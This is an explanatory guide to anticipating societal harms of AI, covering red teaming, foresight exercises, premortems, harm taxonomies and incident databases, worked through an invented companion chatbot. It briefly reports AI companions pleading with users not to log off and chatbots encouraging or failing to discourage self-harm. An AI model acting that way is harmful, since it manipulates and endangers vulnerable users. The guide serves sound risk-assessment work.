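# Anticipating and reducing the societal risks of AI systems: red teaming, foresight exercises and violet teaming

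## Societal risks of AI, and the ways of looking for them before release

The societal risks of an AI system are the chances that it will harm groups of people, institutions or public goods, beyond any harm to a single user. Public goods here are things that many people depend on and nobody owns, such as trust in evidence, fair elections or working courts. This definition, from the technology and democracy researcher Aviv Ovadya, is broader than the one economists use. Developers, companies that deploy AI systems and regulators have several ways to look for these risks before a system is released. In foresight exercises, people work through possible consequences together. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. In violet teaming, which Ovadya proposed more recently, people use the system itself to build defences for the institutions it may damage.

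In an invented example, a developer is about to release a chatbot companion, an app in which a person talks to an artificial character that remembers earlier conversations, answers at any hour and keeps up a friendly tone. The app will open to one million users, and the developer expects each of them to hold five conversations a week, which makes five million conversations a week and about 260 million a year. A fault that appears in only one conversation in 100,000 would still turn up about fifty times a week.

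### Three levels of harm

A model fault is a bad output. A user asks the companion for the number of a crisis line, and it makes one up.

Harm to a user arises when the user acts on one output or a long series of them. For example, a lonely man might talk to an AI companion every evening and gradually stop returning a friend's calls, even if no single message was wrong.

Societal harm reaches people who have never used the companion app. Suppose a city's counselling line loses a third of its callers to the app, and the council assumes that need has fallen and cuts the line's funding. Anyone who then calls the line, whether or not they use the app, finds nobody there. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) imagine a similar case, in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting for a counsellor. One harm they foresee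 is that the department cites heavy use of the chatbot as grounds for cutting in-person services.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) separates evaluation of a system's capabilities from evaluation of human interaction and of systemic impact, because each level calls for a different kind of evidence. In the paper's example of misinformation, output tests can establish how often a system gets facts wrong. Whether those errors mislead anyone depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether the application labels synthetic content. Whether they damage trust in shared media depends on factors outside the product, such as whether fact-checking institutions exist. The argument comes from safety engineering, where checking components one at a time worked fairly well for hazardous materials in closed processes but much less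 well once software and people began to interact freely. Weidinger and colleagues still regard output tests as necessary because they give early warning of later harm.

Other writers classify the risks differently. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) has a middle level for organisations, called "system", which covers what happens when managers or officials use AI outputs in hiring, lending or legal judgments. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, sorts harms by whose interests they damage. A biased facial recognition system that leads to discrimination against a person of colour does individual harm, and the sum of such cases is collective harm. But everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm, and it exceeds the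 sum of the individual cases. Societal risk in the broad sense includes both collective and societal harm.

Smuha, a legal scholar, also explains why waiting for complaints is not enough. European law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices, but they often don't. They may not know that an opaque system has harmed them, the harm to each may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge, or they may have consented to the practice in exchange for something they wanted. The man in the example likes his companion and has no reason to complain on behalf of a counselling line. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund finds a similar gap among regulators, because EU rules mostly come into play when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, whereas many of the effects in question are lawful, gradual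 and spread over a whole population.

Developers' own reports don't fill the gap either. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored these on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of content moderators. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped with product adoption or compliance. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which are harder to evaluate, because those effects depend on how people deploy a model.

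### The Collingridge dilemma

An obvious objection to searching for societal harm before release is that nobody yet knows how people will use the product. In 1980, David Collingridge made this objection one half of a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

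Before launch, the companion's developer could change how much the character remembers, or how it responds when a user wants to log off, with perhaps a few days' work. A year later, a million people may have grown attached to the character as it is, the developer's income may depend on long conversations, and the counselling line may have closed. The code is still easy to edit, but the habits, budgets and closed services around it are hard to change, and they probably account for most of the difficulty of controlling a software product late.

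Collingridge thought control was still possible, and his remedies for the dilemma include keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, managing entrenchment as it develops, and making decisions that people can later correct. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. In the case of the companion, the remedies are reasons to open it to a few thousand users before a million, and to keep the counselling line funded in the meantime.

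The ignorance is also only partial. Genus and Stirling point out that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they lack knowledge of the particular technology. A developer of companions has a fair amount of this broader knowledge. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) chose a chatbot companion as the most mature of four AI uses. They rated it 9 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means it is in full operation.

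Societal risks are hard to anticipate partly because of how people think about risk. Fröhling and colleagues bring together psychological research finding that people undervalue distant outcomes, misread feedback and slow accumulation, and neglect rare events, even extreme ones. Systemic harm, which spreads through several institutions or builds up over many uses so that no single output shows it, tends to have all of those features at once. A team that thinks about risks without a structured method will therefore lean towards near and familiar ones, which is a large part of the case for using such a method.

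### Red teams and blue teams

Red teaming grew out of war games. Early in the nineteenth century the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to that game. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes the colour to the Soviet Union, and credits the US military with the term, which described assigning some of one's own forces to act as the enemy. Appointing an official opponent is a much older practice. The Catholic church established its Devil's Advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood, in the thirteenth century.

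Red teaming reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems and report the weaknesses that needed repair. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. The attacks of September 2001 exposed intelligence agencies' failure to put together what they knew, and red teaming then spread through the US government in a looser form. The CIA set up a Red Cell, and the Army taught officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans.

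An NDU Press (2017) review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* contrasts the usual definition of red teaming, looking at a problem as an adversary would, with Zenko's wider one. His definition includes simulations, probes for vulnerabilities and alternative analysis of an institution's own interests and intentions. The wider definition can be useful for societal risks because harm can occur without an adversary, as when a counselling line loses its funding.

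The standard definitions of red and blue teams come from security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. The red team aims to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. The blue team defends the organisation over a significant period and in realistic conditions, with a neutral "white team" as referee. NIST also uses "blue team" for reviewers who examine a client's network and recommend fixes, often before any red team arrives. At the companion's developer, the red team would be the testers who try to draw harmful behaviour out of the character, and the blue team would be the staff who build its filters, watch for trouble and fix the problems the testers find.

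AI developers quickly took up red teaming after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most of them with backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Later that year, over 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tried to prompt large language models into producing harmful content. An executive order from President Biden in October 2023 made red-team results part of federal oversight, though the government has since rescinded it.

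Red teaming changed as it moved from computer security to AI. A security red team tries to break into a system. An AI red team may do that too, but much of the time its members just talk to the system, because an ordinary user can bring out a hateful or false reply by accident as easily as an attacker can on purpose. Red teaming an AI system therefore means deliberately trying to make it act in harmful or unintended ways, so that the developer finds the faults before others do. Its scope is still unsettled. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents it as a specialised development of computer-security red teaming and urges AI testers to examine the ordinary software around a model as well. Majumdar and colleagues think that in AI the practice has narrowed to faults in the model itself.

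### Foresight and forecasts

In a foresight exercise, people follow a structured procedure to work out possible futures and their consequences, without claiming to predict which one will happen. Much of the practical guidance comes from governments. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives horizon scanning and scenarios as examples of the tools. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, and scenarios are descriptions of what the future might be like.

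A forecaster, by contrast, tries to predict what will happen, usually by extending past trends. The office's *Futures Toolkit* criticises that approach for assuming that the world will stay broadly the same. A forecaster might predict that 30 per cent of the companion's users will still be active after six months (an illustrative figure). People in a foresight exercise would instead suppose that most users are still active, then ask which organisations have lost callers, members or customers to the app and what those organisations do next.

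Unlike risk assessment, foresight does not try to quantify the probability or impact of particular events, according to the OECD's *Futures & Foresight*. Participants choose possible futures because they challenge their assumptions. This lets them discuss developments for which no data exist, but the resulting list is not ranked by likelihood, so someone must still decide which items deserve time and money. The OECD also acknowledges what it calls an impact gap, in which governments commission good foresight and then underuse it.

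The two activities need different standards of success. If the developer foresees that users will drop their friends, redesigns the companion, and users keep their friends, the warning was wrong as a forecast. Katzman and colleagues still count it as a success because people used it to prevent the harm. They would instead judge how the team ran the exercise, what it wrote down, and whether it acted. But a team that judges only its own procedure may not be able to tell whether someone prevented a harm or it was never going to happen.

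### How the methods fit together

In the counselling line example, the developer's staff hold a workshop with a manager from the line, a council budget officer and some people who use companion apps. Together they write out the steps by which late-night conversations could lead to a funding cut. This is a harm scenario, an account of who suffers, from what use of the system, through which steps and with what result. At this stage it is a conjecture, because nobody has shown that any step would lead to the next.

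A red team can test the links that depend on the system's own behaviour. Testers can play a user in distress over twenty conversations and record whether the companion suggests human help, steers the user away from it, or presents itself as a substitute for a counsellor. Weidinger and colleagues note that such tests can also provide evidence about human interaction, because they show how hard it is for a person to misuse a system. But they cannot show what the council will do with its budget, however long the testing continues.

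Violet teaming addresses that link, which lies with the institutions. For instance, the developer and the counselling line might use the companion's own model to generate practice calls for volunteers, or to sort anonymised call records so that the council can see how much need remains when the number of calls falls.

Whoever decides on release then has to weigh the possible harms people have suggested, the test results for those that can be observed in the system, and how prepared the affected institutions are. Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after every safeguard, and a named person or body has to accept or refuse it. Katzman and colleagues say that a team that cannot reduce a risk far enough should consider halting development or keeping a finished system off the market.

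In practice, the workshop and the testing usually inform each other. A tester may discover that the companion produces pleas to stay when users try to log off, which nobody in the workshop had imagined. The workshop can then start from that finding.

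## Setting the scope: the system, the people affected and past incidents

Before a workshop or a test, the team has to agree on the system it is examining, how people will use it, whom it could affect and which kinds of harm count. Later exercises start from this list, so they may miss anything it leaves out.

### The system, its uses and the people it reaches

For the companion, the team should describe not only the model but also who can sign up, how the developer checks ages, what happens when a user mentions suicide, and how the developer makes money. The source of revenue matters because it shapes the product. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, Kristian Hammond, who directs this AI safety centre at Northwestern University, asks developers to change one assumption in their business plan and see what follows. Hammond argues that if Facebook charged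 a subscription, it would no longer aim to keep people on the site all the time. Likewise, a developer that charged a flat monthly fee for its companion would have less reason to make it plead with users who want to log off.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) sorts uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. Suppose the companion's team lists six uses. The developer intends people to use the app for company in the evening and to rehearse difficult conversations. Some will turn to it in a crisis or for medical advice, where a bad answer could do serious damage. A few will misuse it to build a character that imitates a real classmate or to write messages for a romance fraud.

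The next step is to list the people affected. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or feel its effects immediately, while indirect stakeholders are people connected to them, or larger communities. In an example from *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), the direct stakeholders of hiring software are the applicant and the hiring manager, and the indirect ones are the applicant's family and future applicants. An illustrative list for the companion has ten groups: adult users, teenage users, users in acute distress, users' families and friends, people whom a character imitates, targets of fraud, the counselling line's staff, callers to the line who don't use the app, the city council, and the developer's own moderators.

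Most of those groups may never open the app. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Almendralejo, Spain, that suggests this proportion is realistic. Students there used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so no control on their own accounts could have protected them.

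### Choosing a harm taxonomy

A harm taxonomy is a classified list of kinds of harm, which teams use as a reminder. Shelby and colleagues published a widely used one in 2023. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) summarise its five groups in *ECHO*. Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or essentials such as work and housing. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy, control or well-being. Representational harms include stereotyping and erasure. Social system harms are large-scale effects, such as deeper inequality between groups or environmental damage.

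Other lists group risks differently. The brainstorming tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) uses six categories from DeepMind, including malicious uses and human-computer interaction harms. The latter easily covers emotional dependence on an AI companion. Jiao and colleagues criticize general taxonomies because they tend to treat psychological harm as one broad category, and add more specific types for children, such as compulsive use and over-reliance.

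Taxonomies of harm written for individuals fit institutions badly. When Tantalaki and colleagues asked people how a biased diagnostic system might harm a hospital, the most common answer for four of five biases was "diminished health and well-being", which the researchers had to interpret as damage to the hospital's reputation. A team concerned with societal risk should therefore add types of harm that an institution can suffer. The companion's team might use eight types: dependence, injury or self-harm, loss of privacy, financial loss, demeaning treatment, false beliefs, loss of a service, and the weakening of an institution.

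If a team lists six uses, ten affected groups and eight types of harm, it has 6 × 10 × 8 = 480 combinations to consider. Discussing each for ten minutes would take 80 hours. The team needs to choose which ones to discuss, and past incidents are one possible guide.

### What past incidents can and cannot supply

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, where human editors review reports submitted by volunteers, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly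 lead to an incident. The OECD figure includes duplicates, partly because the software may log articles about the same event separately if they appear more than four days apart.

The companion's team can search past incidents by product ("character chatbot"), by mechanism ("dependence") and by the institution at risk ("helpline"). The first search would bring up the case of a fourteen-year-old who talked for months with a character on the Character.AI platform and died by suicide in 2024. Jiao and colleagues, who use the case as a worked example, classify the main failure as over-reliance or misleading human-like design, and list the lack of any routing to crisis help as a contributing failure. From this case, the team learns to check what the app does when a user mentions self-harm, and to test whole relationships as well as single replies, because a harmful relationship may not contain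 any single message that crosses a safety threshold.

Reviewing a larger set of past incidents can show where to look for risks. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found that harm appeared most often alongside misuse, weak governance and deployment circumstances, and less often alongside model defects. The coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so the researchers treat this pattern as provisional.

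Past incidents are a useful starting point because they are concrete and documented, so a sceptical manager can't dismiss them as speculation. But a search finds only what has already happened and been reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers is more likely to pass these filters than slow, diffuse harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that reliance on media coverage leads databases to over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

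The closure of the counselling line would probably not pass the second filter. A caller who gets no answer has no reason to connect this to a companion app, and the council's accounts would record only a saving.

Incident counts are even less reliable than coverage. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US conversations in which a person sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of conversations in which people sought this support grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60 per cent to 33 per cent.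 Anyone who read only the database would have seen a sixfold rise. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers give only a 59 per cent weight to their conclusion that use is growing while harm per conversation is not. Still, the gap between a dozen entries and millions of conversations is far too large for such assumptions to explain.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems, but that outsiders cannot analyse data that isn't shared. If the companion has had a trial period, the search for past incidents should also cover its support tickets and complaints.

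### Software that helps to list harms

Researchers have built several tools for this stage. One of them, AHA! (2023), makes a grid with stakeholders as rows and the system's problematic behaviours as columns. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place, then asks people and a language model to complete it with a harm. In five scenarios, including hiring and disease diagnosis, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 harms, a more varied set than either produced alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that the tool could replace the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. All five scenarios involved systems that make yes-or-no judgments, so the columns included false positives and false negatives. For an AI companion, a team would need columns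 such as "overlooks distress" or "reveals something a user said in confidence".

Farsight works inside the software in which people write prompts for a new application. It shows them news reports of related incidents, along with uses, stakeholders and harms suggested by a language model. Wang and colleagues tested it with 42 people in three groups of 14. Participants listed the harms of an email summariser unaided, then practised on a different product using Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, depending on their group. They then listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. After practising, the Farsight group named 2.42 more harms on average than before, and the group with the simpler version named 3.00 more. The group with the written guide showed almost no change. Raters judged the extra harms no more likely or severe on average, and nobody has shown that the practice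 helped people find the harms that matter most.

The two more recent tools address narrower problems. ECHO connects harms to biases that enter a system through its data, design or use. Tantalaki and colleagues wrote 40 short scenarios covering two fields (disease diagnosis and hiring), five kinds of bias and four stakeholder roles. They gave the scenarios to 251 students at two European universities, mostly in science and technology. Each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each. GPT-4 also answered. The answers varied with the field and the role. For patients, 80 per cent of the answers about a poorly designed algorithm included diminished health. For job applicants, 72 per cent of the answers about unrepresentative test data included lost opportunity.

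The statistical support is weak. Only one of the eight combinations of field and role showed strong evidence that different biases led people to choose different harms (p = 0.001), and four more passed a lenient threshold of 0.10. The answers also reflect what students expect, and some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

A more basic limit of ECHO for societal risk is that Tantalaki and colleagues left out social system harms, because such diffuse effects are hard to trace to particular development decisions. ECHO also starts from bias, and a companion that served every user equally well could still leave the counselling line without callers.

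*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks past incidents by how relevant they are to a new product. Its dataset contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o labels each one on eight features, such as type of technology, field of application and target users. A trained model gives each incident points for wording similar to the product's and for every feature they share, then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The user sees the top five incidents, with scenarios and suggested safeguards.

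To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that matched descriptions by wording alone. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2 per cent) and, for products added later, in 128 of 150 pairs (85.3 per cent). For example, for a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested a case in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations, while the simpler method suggested a dispute over training data.

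Twenty-one graduate students and researchers, all familiar with AI, then used RiskLens to assess a product. They rated their own risk plans higher afterwards on all 11 measures. In response to their comments, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including vulnerable groups, country and existing safeguards. The new version won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4 per cent).

These win rates are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o, the judge, also supplied the relevance scores from which the model learned, so the test partly measures how well the model learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments. A human check on 50 pairs agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time, but one of the researchers made those judgments and another verified them. The 91.4 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier figure because the judge used revised criteria, drawn from the same comments as the new features. Only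 the 21 users rated their own plans, and there was no control group, so they might also have improved their plans after an hour with any list of incidents.

In the expanded model, "vulnerable groups affected" ranks fifteenth of 21 features by weight, far behind deployment setting and field of application. RiskLens therefore mostly finds incidents involving similar products. The companion's team would still have to search separately for cases where a public service lost its users.

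### Who should take part

People who build software tend to think first about how it could fail. In the Farsight study, most participants started with faults such as wrong summaries or insecure storage. One later described this as "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective". In an earlier session with ten Google employees, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts. Such a group would list the companion's made-up phone numbers and leaked chats, but could easily miss the council's budget.

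Specialists in AI ethics are only a partial remedy, because expert judgment can also narrow the list, as Tantalaki and colleagues note. People who know the affected setting supply what both groups lack. The organisers of the workshop in CASMI's *AI Safety* brought in practitioners from medicine, law and journalism, who first wrote down harms individually, then grouped them and mapped their impact. Writing alone first takes little effort and helps prevent one confident participant from setting the agenda.

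The group for the companion might include a volunteer who answers the line at night, the council's budget officer, a teacher, a parent, a clinician and someone who has given up a companion app, as well as the developer's engineers and whoever sets its revenue targets. Language models can play absent stakeholders, but *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that their output reflects biases in their training data. The nine professionals who reviewed AHA! disagreed about whether to consult such a tool at the start or as a later check. Using it later seems safer, because people who see a machine's list first may not think beyond it.

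### Choosing among the 480 and recording the rest

The team can start with the 60 pairs of uses and groups and remove those with no plausible connection. If 35 remain and participants choose at most two harms for each, as in ECHO, there will be at most 70 combinations. Many of these can be merged because they belong to the same chain of events. For example, the line's lost callers, lost funding and unanswered phones affect three groups but form a single harm scenario. After merging, the team might choose twelve scenarios to work out in full.

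Individual scores for likelihood and severity are a poor guide for making that last cut. In the Farsight study, seven people experienced in responsible AI rated 989 harms, with three raters for each. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement. A better rule for the companion is to keep any harm that someone from the affected group considers severe and hard to reverse, and to reserve four of the twelve places for people who never use the app. Past incidents can then help decide close cases, but the lack of one should never be enough to drop a harm.

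The team should also record what it leaves out, with a reason and a date for review. Otherwise nobody can later distinguish a harm that the team judged impossible from one it had no time to discuss. A few illustrative entries:

| Use and group | Harm | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in a crisis; callers who don't use the app | Loss of a service | Full scenario | Severe, and these callers have no reason to complain to the developer |
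| Imitating a real person; the person imitated | Demeaning treatment | Full scenario | Close parallel in Almendralejo |
| Rehearsing a conversation; family and friends | Loss of privacy | Test only | Testers can check what the character remembers and repeats |
| Medical advice; teenage users | False beliefs | Postponed | No children's doctor in the group yet; review before launch |
| Romance fraud; city council | Dependence | Left out | No plausible connection |

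## Running a workshop to imagine consequences

The companion's team now has about twelve harm scenarios to work out in full, most of them still only a line in a table. In a workshop, participants fill in the steps between the product and the harm, and they usually find other harms along the way. Three methods suit this work. In a Futures Wheel, participants start from an event and follow its consequences outwards. In a premortem, they start from an imagined failure and work back to its causes. In abusability testing, they play someone who wants to use the product to hurt a person.

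### The Futures Wheel

A Futures Wheel needs only paper and a pen, and people can make one alone or in a group. Fröhling and colleagues describe the procedure, drawing on the futurists Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon:

1. Write the event in the middle of the page.
2. Ask "If this occurs, then what happens next?" and write the answers in a ring around the event.
3. Ask the same question about each answer, and write the new answers in a second ring.
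4. Do this once more for a third ring. Facilitators often change the question here, to ask what new risks and benefits now arise around the original subject.

Three rings are usually enough. When Fröhling and colleagues tried a fourth, using AI agents as participants, they found it redundant.

The event in the middle should be specific and neutral, because "the companion damages society" would steer every answer. The team could write "A year after launch, a million people talk to the companion five times a week", which is the outcome the developer's business plan aims for. Participants might give five answers: fewer people call the counselling line at night, users tell the companion things they have told nobody else, some users see less of their friends, users ask it about symptoms and medicines, and rival developers release cheaper companions.

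If every question gets five answers, the three rings will hold 5, 25 and 125 entries, or 155 in all. At two minutes each, that is more than five hours of work, and the group would be tired for most of the third ring. The group should therefore prune after each ring. If it keeps three of the first five entries, the second ring will have 15, and if it keeps four of those, the third will have 20. The wheel then has 40 entries and takes 80 minutes.

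To prune a ring, the group first merges duplicates, then strikes out anything that would happen without the product. Rival companions, for example, were probably coming anyway. A vote can settle most of the rest, but it tends to remove entries that only one person understands. Perhaps only the budget officer knows that the council sets the counselling line's funding by the number of calls. To keep such entries, the group can reserve one place in each ring for an entry with a single strong advocate. It should also keep benefits, since a benefit in one ring can lead to a harm in the next. If fewer people call the line, those who still do will get through faster, but the council may then notice that volunteers are idle and cut the line's funding.

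After pruning, four of the chains might look like this (all invented):

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people call the counselling line at night | The council takes the fall in calls for a fall in need | The council closes the night shift, and callers who don't use the app find nobody there |
| Fewer people call the counselling line at night | The people who still call are in worse distress | Volunteers burn out faster than the line can train new ones |
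| Users tell the companion things they have told nobody else | Teachers and doctors hear of fewer problems at home | Child protection staff learn about abuse later |
| Some users see less of their friends | Local clubs lose members | A club that ran a weekly lunch for older people shuts down |

A wheel makes every consequence look equally likely, which is misleading. Suppose that each step in the top row has an even chance of following from the one before. The night shift then has a one in eight chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of closing by that route. Other routes may also lead to closure. If volunteers burn out and leave, the council has another reason to close the night shift, so someone should draw an arrow between those two branches.

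The wheel also helps the team decide what to check. The top row depends heavily on how the council sets the line's budget, which the team might learn from a phone call.

### The premortem

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) argues that many projects fail because people who have doubts are reluctant to speak up during planning. He designed the premortem to help them do so. Everyone agrees to imagine that the plan has failed, so people can raise their doubts as part of the exercise by explaining the failure.

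The project leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out because of politeness or office politics. The members then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

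In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team used it.

The leader has to choose the failure carefully. If the companion's staff hear only that the product has failed, they will probably explain why users left. To focus them on societal harm, the leader could say, "It is two years after launch. The companion has a million contented users, and the city no longer has a counselling line." This failure can happen even if the product succeeds commercially, and discussing it gives staff a chance to talk about decisions they might otherwise defend, such as a revenue target that rewards long conversations.

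#### The 30 per cent claim

Advocates of the premortem often cite a 30 per cent gain, a figure from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein described this result as a 30 per cent increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, points out that this is not what the researchers found. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all be wrong.

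There is better evidence for the method, though not much of it. *The premortem* describes a 2016 experiment in which Gallop and Bischoff put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams had learned to brainstorm and others to run a premortem. An expert panel that did not know each team's method found that the premortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had foreseen the rare, serious problems that the original planners missed. The premortem teams did better on that too. This is about the best test one could hope for, since the project's actual problems were known, but it had at most 25 teams and concerned an engineering project with a clear owner.

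Veinott and colleagues (2010), also described in the chapter, asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, and a team may finish a premortem reassured by untested solutions.

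#### Blaming outsiders and keeping the plan

A premortem may also encourage people to shift blame away from themselves. *Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer (2021), reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they were also more likely to give reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

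These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the finding may not carry over to a product team, though it's easy to imagine the equivalent. The companion's staff might blame the closure of the counselling line on a careless council, weak regulation and users who ignored the warnings. All three explanations might be true, but none would give the developer anything to change. A facilitator can ask the team to name at least one decision by the developer behind each reason.

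A team may keep its plan even when it blames itself for the imagined failure. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Overcomplicated games were among the main worries, but few teams simplified their designs. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of use at the Savannah River Site and strongly endorsed the technique. However, the review was not a neutral test, because the site had already credited premortems with greatly improving its risk identification.

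The last half hour of the companion workshop should therefore go to changing the plan. If someone has written that the revenue target rewarded long conversations, whoever sets the target should either change it or explain in writing why it will stay.

#### A premortem that ends in predictions

Klein's method is for a single project, but people can also apply it to a society-wide failure. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues use current evidence to study how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a future cyber, biological or chemical attack in which AI plays a part. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

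An ordinary premortem produces a list of possible reasons for failure that are hard to check later, particularly if the project goes well. Casper and colleagues instead commit to falsifiable predictions, which some possible observation would prove wrong. The drawback is that predictions about how the first attack will happen are hard to score until an attack occurs, which everyone hopes to prevent.

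The companion's team can make predictions it can check much sooner. For example, it might predict that in the six months after launch, night-time calls to the counselling line will fall by at least 10 per cent (an illustrative figure) compared with the same months a year earlier, while night-time hospital visits for mental health crises will not fall. If calls hold steady, the team has reason to doubt the first link in its chain. If calls and hospital visits both fall, the companion may be helping people, though the team would need to rule out other causes.

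### Abusability testing

In a usability test, a designer gives someone an ordinary task, such as changing a character's name, and watches where the person gets stuck. In abusability testing, the participant has a harmful aim, and the team looks for places where nothing stops them. Participants can work from sketches of the screens, so testing can start before there is a working system for a red team to attack.

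A session might go as follows:

1. Choose one feature, such as the character's memory.
2. Choose a person with a motive and ordinary skills. A jealous partner or a bored classmate is more useful here than an expert hacker.
3. State what this person wants to do, and to whom.
4. Go through the product screen by screen, noting each point at which it helps them and each point at which something could stop them.
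5. Decide what to change, then go through it again as someone who knows about the change.

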